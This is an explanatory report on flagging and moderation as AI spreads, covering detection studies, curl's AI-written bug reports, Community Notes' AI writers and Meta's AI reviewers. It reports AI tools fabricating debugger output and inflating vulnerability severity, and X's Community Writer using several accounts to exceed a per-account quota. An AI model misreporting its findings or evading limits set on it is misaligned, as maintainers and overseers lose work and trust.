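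Fact-checkers already group posts in a similar way. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) describes a method that links any two posts whose embeddings are similar enough, then treats each set of linked posts as one claim that a single fact-check could answer. Because links can form chains, two posts with little in common can end up in the same group if a third post resembles both. To guard against this, the researchers examined the least similar pairs in each group when they chose the similarity cut-off.

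### When one false flag hits many posts

Pooling applies every flag, honest or false, to all the posts the software has grouped together. Three accounts that agree to flag one post could therefore hide its whole group, and an attacker would presumably pick the largest group.

Pooling flags also adds up honest mistakes. Suppose 500 harmless posts discuss the same news event, and each receives an average of 0.02 mistaken flags. The group then averages 10 flags and has a 99.7% chance of reaching a threshold of three. A platform that pools flags therefore has to compare the group's total flags with its total views.

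How often harmless posts end up in the wrong group depends mainly on how strict the matching is. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) grouped posts on X that had nearly identical wording, and when the researchers checked 200 groups by hand, they found only duplicates. Other methods, with no fixed limit on how different two posts could be, grouped many posts that merely shared a subject. A rule strict enough to exclude those posts will also miss many reworded variants.

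Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that false alarms fell unevenly across real channels. When the embedding method was set to catch 80% of the channels in one of the quiet campaigns, it wrongly flagged about 17% of real channels overall, including 30% of the channels focused on alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that repeat the same news agencies or echo one another were most at risk, because this makes them look coordinated. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

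This could get worse as more people write with AI. The researchers also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote everything. Its ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did, and the embedding method barely beat chance. The simulation used a single model reacting to the same news, so it probably exaggerates how similar people's posts would become.

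Acting on a match can be wrong even when the match is perfect. A newspaper that prints a faked photograph to expose it publishes the same picture as the person who faked it, and the hash doesn't cover the caption. Satire and quotation have the same problem. Magomere and colleagues wanted their software to match a false claim to its denial, since one fact-check answers both, but a flagging system that did this would punish the people correcting the claim.

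A sensible compromise is to base the response on how close the match is. Software can block exact copies of child sexual abuse material immediately, because no caption makes it acceptable. It could hold near-copies of other harmful material until someone has read the surrounding text. If a post is similar only in meaning, the software should do no more than move it up the review queue. This takes reviewers' time, but one reviewer can judge a group of variants together much faster than ten can judge them separately.

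### What people can still recognise

None of this helps if users don't flag the first variant. They can flag many kinds of harmful content, such as threats, racist abuse or messages asking for payment in gift cards, without knowing whether AI was involved. But a faked photograph of a bombing does harm because people believe it, and those who believe it have no reason to flag it.

People are generally poor at spotting such fakes. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026 that asked people to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, the researchers explicitly reported no confidence that people did better than chance. The studies differed too much for Ramos to calculate an overall average, but people clearly beat chance in all three results on voices, three of seven on images and only two of 24 on text.

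In one small study in the review, participants who had been warned that they might be talking to a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not been warned. Most of the other studies also told people to look for AI. People scrolling through a feed get no such instruction, so they probably notice fakes less often than the studies suggest.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. A relative who gets a call in a familiar voice is unlikely to listen for odd pauses.

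Results on faces are poor, too. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine studies of realistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did about as well as guessing. Results on video are more mixed. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) cites research in which people did much better than chance on deepfake videos, possibly because they are good at judging how faces move, but that research predates the video generators released in late 2025. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) summarises work on fakes that combine sound and video, and reports that people do considerably worse than specialised software.

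Combining many people's opinions helps only if each person is right often enough. Suppose 1% of the pictures on a site are fakes, and people judge both real and fake pictures correctly 60% of the time. A picture with three independent flags has only a 3% chance of being fake, compared with 84% in the earlier example, where the flaggers were more accurate.

A larger crowd can be worse at spotting the most convincing fakes. In one study in Ramos's review, 104 adults recognised only 29% of images from the generator FLUX.1-dev as fake. If each person has a 29% chance of spotting a fake, a majority of 100 independent people will almost certainly call it real.

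### How Community Notes users handle AI images

Unlike participants in these studies, people who write notes on X can look things up. One note writer exposed a generated picture of a building by comparing it with satellite images of the place. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, analysed more than 150,000 notes on misleading pictures and videos. They sorted the posts into AI-generated media, edited media and real media with a false caption, mostly using software whose labels agreed with a manual check about nine times in ten.

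AI-generated videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for a first note, compared with 9.1 hours for falsely captioned ones. But once someone had written a note, raters were more likely to agree on it. About 36% of the AI videos got at least one note that reached a decision, compared with 30% of the falsely captioned ones, and raters were also more likely to find notes on AI videos helpful. For images, the delay was similar but the difference in agreement was much smaller.

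This fits the idea that noticing a fake is harder than proving it. "This video was made with AI" is also a simpler claim than "this real video shows a different protest", and people may argue less about it. But the study includes only posts that received notes, which excludes any fake that fooled everyone. The agreement rate may therefore partly reflect how obvious the remaining fakes were.

The delay matters because these posts reach many people. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as in the whole collection, and AI videos were 1.25 times as common. Both also drew relatively more likes and fewer replies and reposts than falsely captioned media, which may leave later viewers with fewer comments pointing out the problem.

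Note writers increasingly cite chatbots as evidence, most often Grok. Chrysidis and colleagues tested one version, Grok 4.1 Fast, on about 21,700 pictures from the collection. It recognised 52% of the AI-generated pictures and wrongly labelled 21% of the real ones as AI-generated. Grok may do better when it can search for a picture's source, but its answer based on the picture alone is weak support for a note.

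### Labels, watermarks and detectors

A reliable label would spare users the guesswork. A generator can attach to each file a signed record of how it was made, or hide a watermark in the picture or sound. The record can hold more detail, but it is lost if someone posts a screenshot or a site strips it from uploads. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, though it has to withstand cropping and compression without visibly spoiling the image.

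A third option is to keep the fingerprints of generated images in a registry, which doesn't require altering the images. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) combines such a registry with a detector, because not every image on the internet can realistically be registered.

All three options depend on the company or person running the generator. People who run open models on their own computers can leave out the watermark, and those with the worst intentions have the most reason to do so. Companies also don't label most of the AI-generated material they report to NCMEC.

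In a hypothetical feed, half of the pictures are AI-generated, 80% of those start with a mark, and half of the marks survive reposting. Only 40% of the AI pictures then carry a label. A picture without a label has a 37.5% chance of being AI-generated, but users may take the missing label as a sign that it is real. The actual survival rate is uncertain and probably varies a great deal between platforms.

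Studies cited in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* found that the label "potentially misleading" reduced people's stated willingness to share misinformation more than "AI-generated" did. Most AI pictures are harmless, so a flagger can't tell from an "AI-generated" label whether there is anything to report. But someone has to judge the content before labeling it "potentially misleading".

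Platforms can run detection software on pictures that arrive without a mark, but it has struggled to keep up with the generators. The table shows the share of AI images that four systems caught in the tests by Chrysidis and colleagues, by when people posted the images:

| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61% | 46% |

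RINE and B-Free are specialised detectors, while Gemma 3 and Grok are general AI models. Nobody retrained them for the test, and regular retraining might recover some of the loss. The six systems in the study wrongly labelled between 15% and 31% of real pictures as AI. At those rates, a platform that labelled pictures automatically would discredit many genuine photographs, including some from wars and protests where people already dispute what happened. The platform could more safely use the same software to send a fast-spreading picture to a reviewer, or to ask Community Notes users to look at it before the first note would otherwise arrive.

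## Reports and complaints written by AI

Users usually flag content by clicking a button and choosing a category, but copyright claims, impersonation complaints and reports of security flaws include a written explanation. Reviewers have long treated the quality of that explanation as evidence of whether the report is valid.

### What effort used to show

Writing a detailed complaint once took time and some knowledge of the subject. People who believed they had a case were more likely to make that effort, so length and detail were a rough sign of good faith. Suppose 20% of complaints are justified, and that 50% of the justified ones are detailed, compared with 5% of the rest. A detailed complaint then has a 71% chance of being justified. If language models help everybody, so that 90% of both kinds are detailed, the chance drops to 20%, the same as for any complaint.

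Good writing can also mislead readers. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites research in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity and structure, even when the explanations were wrong.

Checking a report is still expensive. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. The company has an interest in making other people's scans look costly, but even if a check took three minutes, it would cost 40 times as much as producing the finding.

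### How AI reports overwhelmed curl

The best figures on AI-written reports come from software projects, which ask outsiders to report vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Many projects pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each one they confirm. curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, began paying bounties in 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published much of what has happened since.

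The curl project had a security team of seven in September 2025. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg (2025)), assessing one report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several members of the team. Stenberg (2025) describes about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 as "AI slop". By early July, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from a usual rate of about 15% (Stenberg (2025)).

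curl tried several ways to keep the slop out. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that a form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties and left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports.

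The curl project returned to HackerOne in March, still without bounties. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen back to 15–16%. Asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty may still have deterred people who sent junk reports in the hope of money. The tooling changed within a few months of the bounty ending, so curl's figures can't separate the two effects.

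Better reports increased the workload, because maintainers have to investigate them and fix the flaws they confirm. By May 2026, curl's team was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to give the team a rest (*curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва*, 2026). In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that there had been a stretch of about ten reports a day.

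Since October 26, curl has handled all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, but he sees no way to avoid that.

### What a ban on AI reports would lose

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the preceding months, and that "every single one had AI involved to some extent". Many people have told him to ignore anything written with AI, but a ban that people obeyed would have stopped all of these reports. At seven reports a week and a 15% confirmation rate, curl would have missed about one genuine vulnerability a week, unless somebody found the flaw another way. AI tools from the security company Aisle led to the discovery of 35 published curl vulnerabilities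 in roughly a year (Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*).

AI tools still exaggerate how serious a flaw is. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The 11% confirmation rate was below curl's average for the year, partly because the project had raised its standards. Even so, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing.

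*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that Linux maintainers also credit language models with better security reports. But Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate reports, according to a news story cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). Duplicates increase when many people run the same tools on the same code.

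Google's experience was worse than curl's. It suspended the bounty for its open-source software until 2027, saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google paid between $100 and $31,337 for a valid report, while curl by then paid nothing. The rewards may explain part of the difference, since they make it worth sending a report that will probably be rejected.

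A much broader study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI has improved the completeness of bug reports more than their accuracy. The study used language models, with human checks, to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 software projects. AI was involved in 0.7% of the reports from 2024 and 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026. About 51% of the AI-involved reports gave nearly all the information a maintainer needs, compared with 34% of the others. But among reports that got a clear verdict, maintainers confirmed AI-involved reports about as often as others from the same project and quarter.

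The odds that a bug report was confirmed were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to help reproduce the bug, but using AI to write the report made no significant difference. The comparison probably understates the effect of AI, because the group counted as not using it includes reporters who hid their use.

Detail still has some value. Across the collection, the odds of being confirmed were 1.59 times as high for the most complete reports as for those of medium completeness. But most of the collection's reports showed no sign of AI, so the advantage may shrink as more people use it.

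### Copyright and legal notices

False copyright notices were common long before chatbots. Under American law, a platform avoids liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice, so it has a strong reason to remove material before checking the claim. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample drawn from 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent by automated systems to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and 28% were of doubtful validity for other reasons. Many of these were probably careless rather than dishonest.

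Some false notices were deliberate. In 2023 Google sued two men, accusing them of using at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to remove competitors from search results. The false copyright strikes on Instagram exploited a similar weakness, since Meta acted without checking who had complained.

None of these figures counts AI-written notices. The 2016 study is too old to include them, and neither Google's case nor the Instagram strikes show that a language model wrote anything. An attacker hardly needs one for an ordinary copyright notice, which follows a standard form. AI would help more with defamation or privacy complaints, where the reviewer has to judge the complainant's account, and with replies to a platform's follow-up questions.

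Abuse reports on social platforms present the same problem of evidence. The mass-reporting campaigns in Vietnam and Bolivia and the trade in bans are well documented, but they relied on scripts, duplicate accounts and false claims. They do not show that AI is being used to write reports in bulk, though that remains a plausible fear. The risk is probably greatest for impersonation claims and appeals, which allow a written explanation, rather than for reports that only require choosing a category.

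### Invented evidence

A reviewer who distrusts a report can ask for proof, but people can invent that too. In his slides, Stenberg analyzes one report to curl that named a nonexistent function and included made-up output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other software as it runs. The crash that the output supposedly recorded was also made up. curl's maintainers could discover this by reading and running their own code.

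A reviewer can't reproduce a private conversation to check a complaint about it. A user who accuses another of threats may send a screenshot, but people were faking screenshots well before generative AI. A language model makes it easier to invent a long, consistent exchange in the target's style, with plausible replies, and to do so for a hundred targets. A platform that stores readable copies of the messages can compare them with the screenshot, but under end-to-end encryption only the participants' devices can read the messages.

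### What message franking proves

Message franking solves this problem for messages sent through the platform. Facebook introduced it for encrypted conversations in Messenger in 2016. It works in four steps:

1. The sender's app picks a random secret r and combines it with the message m to compute a short code, c = H(r, m). It encrypts m and r together but leaves c readable.
2. The platform can't read the message, but it computes a stamp from c, the sender, the recipient and the time, using a key that only the platform holds. It passes the stamp on with the message.
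3. The recipient's app decrypts m and r and checks that they produce c. If they don't, it rejects the message, so a sender can't avoid accountability by attaching a false code.
4. To report the message, the recipient reveals m, r, c and the stamp. The platform recomputes the code and the stamp, and accepts the message as genuine if both match.

A recipient could falsely attribute a different message to the sender only by finding another secret that produces the same code, which is computationally infeasible. The platform learns nothing about unreported messages.

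Scheffler and Mayer list deniability among the protections of modern encrypted messaging. Deniability means that nobody can prove that a particular person sent a message, even with the recipient's help. Franking largely preserves it because only the platform can check its own stamp, so everyone else would have to trust what the platform says.

However, franking proves where a message came from, not that it broke a rule. "You're dead tomorrow" may be a threat or a remark between friends about a video game. The recipient can also report an angry reply while leaving out the provocation. A reviewer can ask for the surrounding messages, but an honest victim may not want to hand over a private conversation. Franking also doesn't show who typed a message, so it would authenticate one sent from a hijacked account. It can't authenticate a screenshot from another service.

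### Reports that nobody can check

*Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes a reporting system that doesn't try to establish who is right. It is for messages between strangers, such as a recruiter and a possible candidate. The sender attaches a tag with their current reputation, and the recipient can use the tag to report them. The server never sees the messages. At the end of each period, it counts the reports, adds random noise so that the sender can't tell whether a particular person complained, and updates the sender's score.

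Durak and colleagues accept that a group of recipients could report someone out of malice, because false reports are "indistinguishable from valid reports". They limit the damage by allowing only one report per tag, so malicious recipients can't file more false reports than the number of tags the sender gave them. If a recruiter sends tags to 200 people and 15 of them work for a rival, those 15 can file at most 15 false reports, however many accounts they create. Scores also recover over time, unless the reports in one period exceed a threshold.

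This design's strength is that senders decide who can report them by choosing whom to contact. Even a large number of fake accounts is useless unless they first persuade the sender to contact them. The design doesn't suit public posts, which anyone can see and should be able to report. Senders who must be careful about whom they contact may also avoid the strangers Sandi is supposed to help them reach.

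### Making bad reports costly

Now that AI has made reports easy to write, a refundable deposit would help discourage people from sending ones that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a person sends reports that each have a 1% chance of earning a $500 bounty. They make $5 per report on average. If they also had to put down a $20 deposit and lost it whenever a report failed, they would lose an average of about $15 per report.

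How much a reporter loses under a refundable fee depends on which reports earn a refund. If curl had charged $20 for each of the 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November and refunded only the five it confirmed, the sender would have lost $800, although 36 of the other 40 reports identified real bugs. Refunding every report that led to a useful correction would have cut the loss to $80.

Deposits fit bug bounties and commercial copyright claims better than abuse reports. Like registration fees, they would put off people who report as a favour to others, and victims shouldn't have to risk money to complain. The refund also depends on whether the reviewer accepts the report, even if it is false, so someone who charges $60 for a ban gets the deposit back if they fool the reviewer.

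Platforms could also let people file more reports as their record improves, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* lists reputation among the measures that did not work at curl. One possible reason is that many reporters have little record to judge. In data collected by Liu and colleagues, 3,000 AI-involved reports came from 2,316 accounts, or about 1.3 each. A low limit for everyone at least caps the work one account can create. curl now allows each contributor two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

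Evidence that a machine can check is more promising, where it exists. For a software flaw, that evidence is a reproducer, a small test that triggers the fault and can be run automatically before a person reads the report. Liu and colleagues tried this with 53 reports of bugs found by AI. For each report, they included a reproducer, reran it on the latest version of the software and had a person review the report. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not reached a clear verdict on the other 14. That 70% confirmation rate is far above the 26% in their main collection, but these bugs came from automated testing that tends to find real crashes, so the checks don't explain the whole difference.

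A reproducer, the test meant to demonstrate a bug, may itself be wrong. Maintainers rejected 24% of the reproducers that reporters said AI had written, compared with 5% of the others, though only 34 were reported as AI-written. A working reproducer also doesn't show that a bug is dangerous. The 45 findings sent to curl came with reproducers, but only five were vulnerabilities. Google began demanding stronger proof for some open-source reports in March 2026, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), but still had to suspend the program in October.

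For copyright claims, a platform could check whether the supposed original appeared online before the supposed copy, and whether the claimant controls the account that posted the original. These checks would catch many strangers who claim other people's work, but they would hinder a photographer whose pictures were stolen before she published them. Platforms can rarely run comparable checks on harassment reports, because the same words can be abuse or a joke.

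The remaining option is to require reporters to identify themselves. Liu and colleagues recommend that a named person answer for every report written with AI, partly because maintainers often can't resolve a report without someone to question. Of 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments. Platforms can reasonably check identity for copyright claims, since the claimant is asserting ownership and asking for someone else's work to be removed. They shouldn't require it for reports of abuse, because the reporter may face retaliation.

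## AI that drafts notes and sorts reports

Limits based on an account's record work best when a few accounts do most of the writing, as with the AI programs that write Community Notes on X. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted 24 of these programs, which wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or about 1,300 each. X uses each program's record to decide how many notes it may submit per day. By contrast, people who used AI to report software bugs sent about 1.3 reports per account.

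### From trial to daily quota

X opened its interface for AI note writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind the system.

Each AI writer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. It receives lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from several users. The longest has about 24,400, and a single indirect sign of doubt can put a post on it. X also considers how a user's earlier requests turned out, so a request is much like a flag weighted by the user's reputation.

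New writers start with an automated trial of their 50 most recent notes, which takes up no raters' time. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must not look like harassment or abuse. A small language model trained on past ratings also predicts whether people would find each note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has shown to the public, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

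The trial is easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that started it, only 5 failed a quality check. Another 13 never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but published nothing, and 32 went on to submit notes to raters. The checks don't test whether a note is true or whether the page behind a working link supports it.

The daily quota is stricter. It depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes submitted

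X calculates this for the last 100 notes and for the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't lose quota for covering posts that few people see. The table shows the quota at several hit rates, and how many more notes would succeed than fail each day if the hit rate held:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Successes minus failures |
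|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can therefore get about 20 times as many notes shown. To limit sudden changes, an established writer also may not submit more than five times its recent daily average, unless that would be fewer than five notes. If raters reject three of its last five decided notes, its quota drops to five a day, and if they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two.

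Raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note but otherwise rate it like any other. Whether the public sees it depends only on their ratings, which go through the same formula that checks for support from both sides.

### What the quota prevents and what it rewards

AI can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. In Purnell's data, people cast about 165,000 ratings a day. If a program could submit 10,000 notes a day and each drew ten ratings, those notes would use up 100,000 of the daily ratings. Under the quota, a program that never succeeds can submit five notes, which would draw about 50 ratings.

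But the quota applies to each account, so someone who runs several accounts can exceed it. X's own program, the Community Writer, does this. In June 2026 it submitted notes on more than 1,300 posts a day, although a single account may submit at most 500. An attacker could do the same with bad notes. A hundred accounts that always failed could together still submit up to 500 notes a day, and verifying their phones would cost only $10 at 10 cents each, the average price for X. But each account would also have to pass the trial, and a hundred new writers would be conspicuous in a program that only 65 accounts had tried to join.

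The quota also adjusts slowly. Purnell found that AI notes took a median of six hours to get a verdict, so a writer with an excellent record could use up a day's quota on bad notes before raters rejected the first one. That would waste raters' time, but the notes wouldn't appear without support from both sides.

The quota also rewards approval by raters rather than accuracy. Suppose one writer sticks to obvious fakes and has a hit rate of 20%, while another corrects disputed election claims and has a hit rate of 8%. Even if every note by both writers is true, the first is allowed to submit up to 500 notes a day and the second only 36.

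X's developers trained parts of the Community Writer on earlier ratings, so it drafts notes that people will probably like and discards many of the others. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and can delete the note after only three ratings if they suggest it will fail. This saves raters a lot of work, but it might also let a small group that rates early get a good note withdrawn, a risk that Miller and colleagues don't discuss.

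### How well AI notes do

Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown, while its notes received 22% of ratings. When it and another writer both wrote notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

Miller and colleagues also report that the number of notes shown per day, counting all writers, rose 86% between August 2025 and September 2026. They attribute this partly to AI writers, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much AI writers contributed. In late 2025 X also added the second scoring model, which Laprevotte explains can publish notes with fewer ratings.

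Of the posts with a shown note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had none from AI. The researchers take the 42% as a sign that AI covers posts people would have missed. Some of those posts would probably have received a human note later if the AI had not written one first, so the real gain is smaller by an unknown amount.

Purnell's study comes from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes in his data and 8.9% of the human notes. Each shown AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each shown human note. These figures overstate AI's advantage because AI writers get lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post.

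Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The two MIT researchers ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI notes probably did worse because the AI had to wait until enough users had questioned a post. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings.

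Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings, which run from 0 to 1. Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. In the fitted model, the advantage is also about 0.10 for a left-leaning rater at −0.5 on X's scale, but only about 0.01 for a right-leaning rater at 0.5. This difference matters because the system requires support from both sides.

Li and Bakker then recalculated the note scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This is good evidence that raters liked the AI notes at least as much as the human notes when the same people rated both. Li and Bakker have published with X's Community Notes staff before, but they released their program's code and used ratings by ordinary contributors.

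### Mistakes and sources

None of these studies had experts check whether the notes were true, so the best available evidence on errors is raters' complaints. In Purnell's data, raters marked AI notes incorrect in about 10% of all ratings, compared with 11% for human notes. Raters were less likely to complain about bias or speculation in AI notes.

The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. Raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Purnell describes an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from but didn't account for the post being a joke. He estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes they considered unnecessary.

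Every AI note in the data cited at least one link, compared with 88% of human notes. Posts on X made up 8% of the links in AI notes, Wikipedia 5.7% and Reuters 3.6%. A post on X can be excellent evidence, such as the original of an edited video, but it can also be another false claim.

When users request a note, they can suggest X posts as sources, and one of the Community Writer's two writing models receives a list of the most popular suggestions. An organised group could therefore try to choose both the post the Community Writer writes about and some of the evidence it uses. The program does its own research and filters its drafts, and raters still make the final decision, but Miller and colleagues don't report testing it against such a group.

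### A few writers and too few raters

Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, which describes the people behind AI writers as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But X's Community Writer alone wrote 52% of the notes shown in June, so several of the eight accounts were probably X's own. X now drafts about half of the corrections its users see. Raters can reject these notes, but they can't approve a correction that nobody wrote. If the program handles a subject badly, about half of the system's output will have a gap there.

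Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes showed that people valued them. Indicator argues that AI notes are replacing human writers, but the numbers through March 2026 don't support this. People wrote about 60,000 to 70,000 notes in each full month of Purnell's study, with no clear decline. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that everyone other than the Community Writer, including other AI programs, submitted roughly 60,000 notes in four weeks of June. Human writing may have fallen since the winter, but it hasn't collapsed. A longer-term decline is still possible, because people whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing them.

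Raters are in shorter supply than writers. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is roughly the minimum for a note to appear. Purnell estimates that if raters got to 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would show about 6,200 more. That assumes the neglected notes would succeed as often as those with a verdict, 88.8% of the time. This seems optimistic, since volunteers can skip notes that don't seem worth rating.

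X has also tried having people improve AI notes instead of only judging them. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions up to early May. Feedback generally made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the main claim. Yet X showed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone. The 211,850 ratings and suggestions average only about 11 per version, and each revision counts as a new note, so the feature spreads raters even more thinly.

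### Meta's AI reviewers

Meta lets AI make many decisions about reported content without a user vote. In March 2026, it announced that more advanced AI systems would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content and the detection of scams and drug sales (Meta, 2026). People would still make the riskiest decisions, including appeals against account bans. A new AI assistant can also report scams and impersonators for users, so one AI system may file a report that another decides.

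Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Meta aimed to raise that share to at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same report but says Meta had already reached half in 2025.

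Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Before deploying a model, the company compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The test is sensible, but Meta has a strong interest in the result. The Financial Times expects the shift to AI to save the company billions of dollars a year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October that platforms had disclosed little about how they test such systems.

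A 13% reduction also leaves most mistakes in place. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines this as the share of content Meta acted on that broke its rules. About 90 of every 1,000 actions on Facebook are therefore wrong. If those were all human mistakes, a 13% reduction would leave about 78. If cheaper review then led Meta to act on twice as much content, there would be about 157 mistakes in 2,000 actions. These precision figures cover all of Meta's enforcement, so they don't measure how well its AI reviewers do.

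Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives a figure that sounds much better, stating that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in one quarter. But most of those posts are harmless and never come up for review. For 200 billion posts, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 million wrongful removals.

### Reports of wrongful removals

An insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that Meta had too little oversight for such a fast change. Other employees told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that some review teams had shrunk by half (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some of these critics may fear for their jobs, but they also see cases that outsiders don't.

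Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts over alleged fraud, and Meta rejected her appeal a week later. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's reply that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. These cases are good evidence that Meta's automated enforcement makes serious mistakes, but not evidence that the new models make more of them than people did.

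An average error rate can also hide mistakes that affect one side more than another. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta had restricted some of its posts. It also pointed out that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into "future president". Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates differently, but electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate. Meta's remedies included having a person review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising account.

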